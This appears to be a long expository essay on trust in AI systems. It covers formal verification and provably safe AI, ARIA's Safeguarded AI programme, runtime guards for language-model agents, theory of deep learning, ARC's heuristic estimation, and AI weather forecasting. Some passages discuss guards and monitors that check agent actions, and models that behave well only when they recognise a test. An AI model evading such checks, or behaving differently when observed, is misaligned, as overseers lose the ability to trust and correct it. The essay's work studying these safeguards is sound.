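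Most engineers treat a guard as one safety measure among several. In *Provably safe systems*, however, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their main argument is that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They would therefore require an AI, even one that nobody trusts, to supply a proof with each design or action, as in generate-and-check.

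The plan starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro add hardware that runs only programs that carry such a proof. They would extend this to other machines through "provable contracts", secure devices that check an action against formal rules before a drone, a robot or a chip factory can carry it out. People would write the specifications, with help from AI.

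In this plan, AI would discover an algorithm and then rewrite it as ordinary verified code. The programs that finally run would mostly not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Tegmark's 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI* includes a small example. A tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers, then produced Python code for the algorithm. The researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

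Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a system has no proof of safety, a malicious AGI will very likely find and exploit its weaknesses. That is a good reason to want proofs against a capable adversary, but a proof doesn't necessarily remove the weaknesses. In the same talk, Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, but the theorem about the car rules out a collision only where the brakes deliver 6 m/s². An adversary could wait until ice reduces the braking below that.

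One of Tegmark and Omohundro's own examples shows how little a true theorem can guarantee. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Yet they mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles required the correct code would have been sound during those years, but it would have ruled out an unauthorised launch only on the assumption that nobody could guess the code.

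Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, are more moderate. They recommend also using testing and other methods that take less effort, and they expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail.

### Landing on Mars and modelling a virus

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so eliminating every software failure would still leave most of the risk.

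Dickson's most detailed example concerns a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI that can verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, which had two billion atoms and was much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and when Google's researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

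Omohundro replied to Dickson that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. For a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so the weight can't move further than √(2E/k) from its resting position, however long it bounces. Omohundro also expects designers to build systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. This is a good reply for springs, brakes and computer chips. It doesn't help much with viruses and people, because nobody designed them to be easy to verify.

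Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower system, a synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, which requires no model of the human body, so Dickson's biological objection doesn't apply. However, the guarantee covers only what is on the list.

People are hard to model too, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving the system safe in every case. This can severely restrict the car. Suppose a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Someone walking 2 metres from the car's path could then be in front of it in 0.67 seconds. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to work, so the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 1 m/s or less, a slow walking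 pace. If the model instead assumes that people stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the proof then holds only if every pedestrian does so.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But showing that no permitted action causes harm may take a much better model than finding one plan that works. Their stronger answer is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. Testers who assume that future inputs will resemble current ones often leave that assumption unstated.

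Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A computer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but checking that its circuits match the proof could mean taking the machine apart. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dalrymple and colleagues propose chips and sensors that reveal tampering and erase their secret keys. These would make inspection easier, but somebody would still have to confirm that the manufacturer built them as specified.

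### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Advice to leave a secure job could ruin one person and suit another. One could instead require that an AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes.

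Engineers can use a measurable proxy, such as the number of people who end up in hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match our judgement in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. A hospital AI that had to minimise recorded complications could do so by turning away the sickest patients. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

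They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that AI could help write one, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results. The comparison with other approaches is only partly fair. A developer who trains a model on human ratings also uses an imperfect measure of good behaviour, but doesn't present the result as a guarantee.

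Some of the paper's examples are much easier to specify than others. For translating code from one programming language to another, the specification is mainly that both programs do the same thing, which people can make precise. For a medical AI, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. These goals describe what a good doctor does, but they don't make it any easier to prove that a system achieves them.

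### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI act in critical settings only under mathematical guarantees. ARIA sought teams to apply it to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

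ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, when it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second phase of its applications to physical systems, but let existing first-phase projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

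In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The agency's 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

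Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a firewall's surroundings are mostly other software, which people can describe exactly. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But because of the change of plan, the current programme will produce less evidence on whether guarantees can cover hospitals or energy markets, where Dickson's objections matter most.

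Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, partly through neural certificates. For the car, a certificate could be the spare distance, which is the clear road ahead minus the stopping distance. If the guard keeps this number from falling below zero, the car can't hit a stationary obstacle. People may not be able to write such a formula for a power grid, but a neural network could learn one, and a verifier could then check that it has the required properties. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes to tools that help people examine them.

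### Agents that meet a guard

Language-model agents that book flights or change files also act in surroundings made of software, so they seem well suited to guards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents and found no system that gives formal guarantees for whole tasks.

They consider specification the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced formally valid output 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations matched the meaning of the description. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better. A verifier can't detect a translation that is formally valid but has the wrong meaning, so it may pass an unsafe plan.

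Guards that check an agent's actions as it works are the most mature technique in the survey. One of them, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and added milliseconds of overhead per rule. But such guards usually check only one or a few steps ahead, and they can't check actions the agent hasn't yet proposed.

Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't get the task done. In a study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, agents handled customers' requests under a company's rules. A guard blocked up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. After a refusal, they often got stuck proposing other forbidden actions.

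This evidence comes from a single study of two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has repeated it. Dantas and colleagues rate its certainty "Very Low", as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assess. More capable agents may recover better from a refusal. But the study's findings are consistent with a benchmark of web, mobile and robot tasks, in which even the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying every safety rule.

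A system called Agent-C achieved better results by replacing forbidden actions. While the model is writing an action, a logic solver checks it against rules about the order of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. If the action would break a rule, Agent-C generates one that complies. With OpenAI's GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks, and compliance was measured only against the rules the researchers wrote down.

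Besides rejecting dangerous commands, the car's guard makes sure that the car can still stop safely after every command it accepts. Many agents' guards don't ensure that the agent can stop safely. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the guard then blocks the new booking, the customer is left with no flight. To prevent this, the specification has to treat the two steps as one and require the agent to secure the new seat before giving up the old one.

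## What a scientific theory of deep learning could offer

The stopping distance that protects the car comes from the laws of motion, which physicists tested long before cars existed. Nobody has comparable laws for the neural network that drives it. Such laws would be a different kind of theory from the proofs about seL4 or the guard. Each proof covers one system, whereas a scientific theory predicts how a whole class of systems behaves, and people accept it because its predictions keep matching measurements.

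People who call for more theory in AI often want both guarantees and explanations. Grindrod (2026), in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, describes mathematical structure as the scaffolding of intelligent systems. He expects mathematics to supply provable results and performance bounds, and also to explain when learning algorithms converge and when they fail. But researchers could have an excellent science of neural networks and still have no proof about any particular network.

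### Learning mechanics

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a science of it is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because the gradient moves the weights during training much as a force moves an object. Researchers in most sciences have to infer the equations behind what they observe, but in deep learning people wrote the rule that updates the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. The problem is still hard because billions of weights interact and nobody has a simple description of the data.

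Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks often become simpler to describe in a limit such as infinite width, much as the ideal gas law treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles.
- Some measurements follow simple empirical laws.
- Theorists have worked out how to choose several hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training.
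- Different networks often turn out alike. Image generators with different architectures, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The smallest solvable network with two layers multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so its output is w₂w₁x. Suppose that the right answer is ax and that both weights start at the same small value. If s is the product w₂w₁ and training takes very small steps, then (in suitable units of time)

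ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

At first s is tiny and hardly grows, then it rises steeply and levels off at a. Starting from s₀, it takes about ln(a/s₀)/(2a) units of time to reach a/2. With s₀ = 0.001, that is about 3.5 for a = 1 and 1.0 for a = 4. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger network without non-linear functions learns many such components side by side, so it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

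One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Let z be the distance from the minimum in that direction and λ the sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes z to

(1 − ηλ)z

If λ is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Training did not collapse in experiments where every step used all the training data, although one would expect it to once λ passed 2/η. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, or about 100 for a learning rate of 0.02, and stayed there. Theorists later explained that the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

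### Forecasts for models that nobody has trained yet

Scaling laws are the best-known empirical laws in the field. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new text falls as a power of the computation used in training:

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, and researchers fit the constants a and b to experiments. Laws of the same form hold for the amount of data and the number of weights.

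Suppose that a developer trains one small model with 10¹⁸ operations and another with 10¹⁹, and that their losses are 3.0 and 2.7. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the loss by 0.9, which makes b about 0.046. A model trained with 10²² operations should reach

2.7 × 0.9³ = 1.97

and the two small runs together cost about a thousandth as much as the large one. (In practice a developer would fit the curve to more than two points.) The curve has to flatten eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss down to zero.

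This power law is closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's law of force. The formula fits the measurements, but according to Simon and colleagues, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and no existing theory can reliably calculate b from the data and the architecture. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict where the law will stop holding.

Theory has helped more with choosing the learning rate. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computation. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model but not on a very large one. In the standard set-up, the best value for a small model is too high for a wide one.

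A short calculation suggests why. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that one training step changes every weight by about η, and that these changes reinforce one another. The neuron's sum then changes by about nη, so a layer 16 times as wide gets 16 times the change. The remedy is to let the learning rate depend on the width:

η = η₀nᶜ

In this example c = −1. If a rate of 0.004 works best at width 256, the developer should use 0.00025 at width 4,096.

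The maximal update parameterization, or µP, gives exponents for scaling the learning rate and the size of the initial weights with network width. It came from the study of infinitely wide networks, where theorists found that if training neither diverges nor has no effect, the network's internal representations either stay frozen or adapt to the data. µP makes them adapt. When researchers used it to train transformers of different widths, the best learning rate was nearly the same across widths. However, the mathematics strictly applies only to the infinite limit, and Simon and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully explain why µP works so well at realistic widths.

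### Good averages and bad answers

Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Generalization bounds are worst-case, and for large models they are often too loose to be informative. Accurate average-case predictions are more useful for deciding how to train a model, though they are much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

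Suppose a model has an average loss of 1.97 on a medical leaflet of 1,000 tokens, one of which is the dose. If the probability it gives to the correct dose drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 4.6, but the average over the leaflet rises by only 0.0045, or about 0.2 per cent. A forecast of the average loss that is accurate to within 1 per cent therefore can't distinguish a model that nearly always gets the dose right from one that nearly always gets it wrong.

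Physics also predicts averages, and engineers can rely on it to keep a boiler from bursting because pressure is an average over an enormous number of molecules, so no single molecule matters. A language model, however, can do harm with one answer. When harm adds up over many uses, as with a filter that loses a few legitimate emails a day, the operator does need an average. Even then, the theory would have to predict errors on that task, which scaling laws for next-word loss don't do.

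In an older article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says AI has some theories of what intelligence is and how to design systems, but lacks a theory of how a system can survive in a dangerous, open world. Learning mechanics has so far added mostly to theories of how to design systems.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to help with safety indirectly. They point out that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. A mature theory could also give mechanistic interpretability the exact definitions it mostly lacks. Researchers look for the "features" a network has learned without an agreed mathematical definition of a feature. Better definitions might help people find shorter proofs about networks, like those for the tiny transformers that pick out the largest number.

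### Objections to the project

The most obvious objection is that capable people have tried to build a theory of deep learning for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems most worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that many more researchers from other fields have joined the effort. Major sciences also usually took several decades to develop. These are fair reasons not to give up, but they would apply equally well if no one were ever going to find such a theory.

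They largely accept a second objection, that theorists understand only networks that are primitive compared with a large language model. They expect partial theories to be useful long before a complete one exists, and µP supports that expectation. But µP is only modest evidence for a general theory, since a developer could also have found such a rule by experiment. It also helps people train a model but doesn't show whether the trained model is safe.

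Another objection is that the theory is about weights and gradients, when what matters is how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues reply by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary. Most questions about trust belong to the psychology, which they place furthest from learning mechanics. Learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even if it succeeded completely, an auditor could still have most of the work to do.

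Some critics want a theory of data instead, because a network's abilities depend heavily on patterns in its training data. Simon and colleagues want both. In the sympathetic essay *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in this area admits they haven't yet found a satisfying theory of data.

A final objection is that AI systems may develop a theory of deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI. That is a guess about the pace of AI progress, but they also give a reply that doesn't depend on it. Unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves, people will have to oversee them, and a theory that only an AI can understand would be of little help.

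### Estimates without proofs or samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is looking for a method between a proof and a test. Its researchers study heuristic arguments, in which they calculate an estimate from a network's weights, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a calculation involves 100 errors of up to 0.01 each. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, the total will typically be 0.1 or less. A heuristic argument can use this lower estimate, but it can't rule out a total of 1. The short proofs about tiny transformers lost most of their strength because they had to allow for worst cases of this kind.

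The difference between heuristic estimation and sampling is less obvious. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks ten of them at random and finds that seven do. The sampling estimate is 70 per cent. A heuristic estimator starts by presuming that the share is half and that the numbers are independent of one another. It counts the ten results but keeps its estimate for the remaining numbers at 50 per cent, so its overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50 per cent, which is very nearly right.

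ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour will resemble examined behaviour. An estimate that relies on this assumption can be badly wrong if the assumption is false. A mechanistic estimator would be valuable for models that can recognise a test, because it would not use good behaviour in tests as evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

*Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave its researchers a concrete goal: to estimate a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The work is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

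The small network from the section on verification, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, illustrates how such an estimator can find an average output without running the network. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so h₁ and h₂ each average about 0.56, and y averages about 1.13.

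Adding another layer would make this harder, because its average output also depends on how much y varies. The variance of y is 0.73. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent would give 1.36, because it ignores that only one of them can be positive at a time. An estimator therefore has to track how neurons vary together.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones the variances and covariances, while the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method carries them through the network one layer at a time. For networks with a fixed number of layers, width n and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that reaching a typical error of ε takes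 time proportional to

n/ε²

compared with n²/ε² for sampling, as long as ε is no larger than about 1/n.

They tested the method on random ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

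The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues used a cumulant method to estimate the probability that an output neuron's input would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities near 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30 per cent. Sampling with 5,695 runs would almost certainly have found no such event, which would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,900, with 95 per cent confidence. But that bound holds for whichever system is tested. The cumulant method gives no such assurance about a particular network, because its error is an average over networks with randomly chosen weights.

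Depth remains a serious problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ when the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 with n fixed would make that bound 512 times larger.

ARC and the platform AIcrowd turned the problem into a public contest in 2026, and the first-phase results are consistent with this. The networks had 32 layers and a width of 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published entries, cites measurements in which the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers switched to networks with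 16 layers and a width of 1,024, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. That makes L/n 1/64, the same as for a four-layer network of width 256.

All these networks have random weights, whereas deployed networks have been trained. Training gives the weights structure, which can make a presumption of independence fail badly. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random.

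ARC plans to detect structure in a model as it appears during training and feed that structure to the estimator as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC would also need a description of the inputs that a real chatbot receives, and a mathematical definition of the catastrophe whose probability it wants to estimate, which is the specification problem again.

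### New money for theorists

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to combine the two kinds of theory in a programme called AI Quantified. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that some teams are developing mathematical theories that predict the outputs of transformers with formal guarantees. Kitware, a software company, leads the testing and is building a toolkit called MAGNET to compare the predictions with the behaviour of full-size models.

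This arrangement is sensible because a guarantee about a trained model will rest on assumptions about its data or weights, and experiments can show that an assumption is false, as Csmith's tests did for CompCert. At a workshop in Seoul in July, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, also presented work that uses AI to translate such theories into Lean, which can check their reasoning but not their assumptions.

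The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, argues in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026) that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely, reproducibly and rigorously. After the medal he announced that he would join OpenAI, but in September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I fear for our safety"), the institute is starting with 10 million dollars from the funder Coefficient Giving and is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. It plans to work with OpenAI and other laboratories, and its first research term begins in January 2027.

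## Trusting a system because it has worked

People already rely on the models that Tsimerman's institute plans to study, with no proof and little theory to justify it. If they are right to do so, it must be because the models have worked so far. Statisticians were debating this kind of trust long before chatbots existed.

### Accuracy before explanation

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box. Inputs x go in, responses y come out, and the statistician wants to predict y or to learn how the box works. Data modellers assume a formula for the inside of the box, such as

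y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + noise

and then estimate the constants and interpret them as facts about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown. They look for any function that predicts y accurately on cases they kept out of the fitting. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers, and he thought they relied far too heavily on their formulas.

Breiman's main argument is that conclusions from a fitted formula are about the formula, so they may be wrong if it copies nature poorly. The usual checks often fail to reveal this. In one simulation, he made the true relationship increasingly non-linear, and standard tests did not reject a linear formula until the mismatch was extreme. Many formulas can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting equations may have almost the same error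 but imply that different variables matter. Accuracy on new cases directly measures how closely a model reproduces what nature does.

The most accurate methods also tended to be the hardest to understand. Breiman could explain a decision tree, which is a sequence of simple questions, to a room of judges. Nobody can easily follow how a "forest", which takes the majority vote of many trees, reaches its answer. But on a set of handwritten postcode digits, a single tree misclassified 17.1 per cent of the test cases, while a forest misclassified 6.2 per cent. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

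Having many good models is a problem for his side too. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. A test set can't show which of them will do best on a new kind of input. The transformers that predicted orbits had the same problem.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a historical argument for the same preference. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of it. Researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a system get better results at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method overtakes them. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal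 tract. If the pattern continues, insisting on systems that people designed from principles they understand will mean accepting much worse performance.

But Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best. In chess, the rules determine who won, and a bad move can at worst lose the game. Someone who asks for medical advice may have no equally clear way to tell whether the advice was good, and bad advice could do them much more harm.

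### Predictions and causes

The statistician David Cox, replying to Breiman, accepted that a purely empirical method may be better for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where the near future resembles the data. Other predictions concern conditions the data don't cover, such as Cox's example of how many fewer cancers there would be in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10 per cent less. Breiman agreed that such questions call for a model based on scientific knowledge. Bradley Efron, another statistician, added that a post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, whereas most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to identify causes.

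Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, explains why data alone may not identify them. His notation separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

P(y | x) = the probability of y among cases where we observe x

P(y | do(x)) = the probability of y if we make x happen

In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The extra beats might have caused the deaths, or damage to the heart might have caused both. Suppressing the beats would save lives in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Both explanations could lead to exactly the same patient records, so collecting more records of this kind could not show which was right.

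Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. In the randomized Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A model trained on records from before the trial could have predicted accurately who would die and still been useless for choosing treatment.

In his blog post *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Pearl arranges questions on a "ladder of causation", with association on the lowest rung, intervention on the next, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) on the highest. Answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one, which comes either from experiments or from assumptions about how the data arose. Pearl allows that once a causal model has established what to estimate, Breiman's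 methods can safely do the estimating, even if nobody can interpret the algorithm.

Language models complicate this argument because their data include descriptions of experiments and causes. When asked about ChatGPT in an interview (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof. With some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly explained why a prisoner would still die if one of two riflemen held his fire. Pearl thought it had no causal model of its own and would not transfer the reasoning to a similar problem, but he was judging the models of 2023. He also accepted that reinforcement learning gives a system data about interventions, because the system tries actions and receives the results.

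So the ladder doesn't show that a language model must fail at causal questions, but a model that takes its causal knowledge from text depends on that text being right. The medical literature of 1985, for example, would have given a model trained on it plenty of support for the mistaken practice of suppressing extra heartbeats.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of trust based on results, because theory-driven and data-driven systems forecast the same events and anyone can check the outcome. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of each.

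The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is theory-driven. It divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres across and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each box over a short time. It repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so meteorologists approximate their effects with formulas that they adjust to match observations. The forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines measurements with an earlier forecast.

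The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. As ECMWF (2026) explains, the system feeds each prediction back in to obtain the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. One version produces an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts with small variations. If 10 of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the estimated chance is 20 per cent. No one programmed the laws of motion into AIFS. The developers first trained the ensemble version on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, called ERA5, and then, according to ECMWF, fine-tuned it on more recent analyses.

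AIFS is now more accurate than IFS on most measures. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the IFS forecast of air temperature near the ground has improved by about 1 per cent a year, and that AIFS adds another 10 to 15 per cent. At the old rate, IFS would have needed a decade or more to improve that much. Outside the tropics, AIFS typically makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large temperature errors in winter, but it does worse than IFS in mountainous areas.

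The pattern is similar for other variables. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report a typical reduction in error of 5 to 15 per cent. For rain and snow it is about 10 per cent, which lets forecasters look half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than IFS, but tends to underestimate their strength.

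This looks like another case of Sutton's lesson, though the data came from theory-driven models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most AI weather models depend on ERA5 and the IFS analysis for training and forecasting. Physics-based software produced both datasets. The record of AIFS is therefore evidence about a neural network that starts from a physics-based estimate of current weather. It doesn't establish that ECMWF could do without the physics. ECMWF aims to combine the data-driven and physics-based approaches.

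A system built on known laws can have unexplained faults too. During the European heatwaves of 2026, IFS underestimated the highest temperatures. Magnusson (2026), in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, calls this a long-standing deficiency whose cause nobody has clearly identified despite several investigations. In two examples, near London in May and Angers in June, the short-range AIFS forecasts came closer to the observed temperatures. Over Germany, however, AIFS had the larger warm bias.

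### Record-breaking weather

People need forecasts most when the weather is dangerous, but the worst weather is rare, and a data-driven system's training data may contain nothing like it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Science Advances, 2026) compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast with leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. These AI models often have lower average error, but the physics forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

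In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly by removing all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data. The model forecast global weather about as accurately as one trained on all the data, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

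Part of the trouble with records comes from how researchers train and score the models. Suppose that tomorrow's maximum will be 45 °C with a probability of 0.1 and 38 °C otherwise, and that 45 °C would be a record. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the single number that does this is the mean:

0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 38 = 38.7 °C

This forecast never predicts the record, even though it correctly reflects the odds. One run of a physics model simulates one way the weather might develop, so some runs will reach 45 °C. If researchers look only at the days when a record was broken, the physics model has an advantage, but a useless model that forecast 45 °C every day would do even better.

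A fairer test scores the whole set of possible outcomes on all days. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

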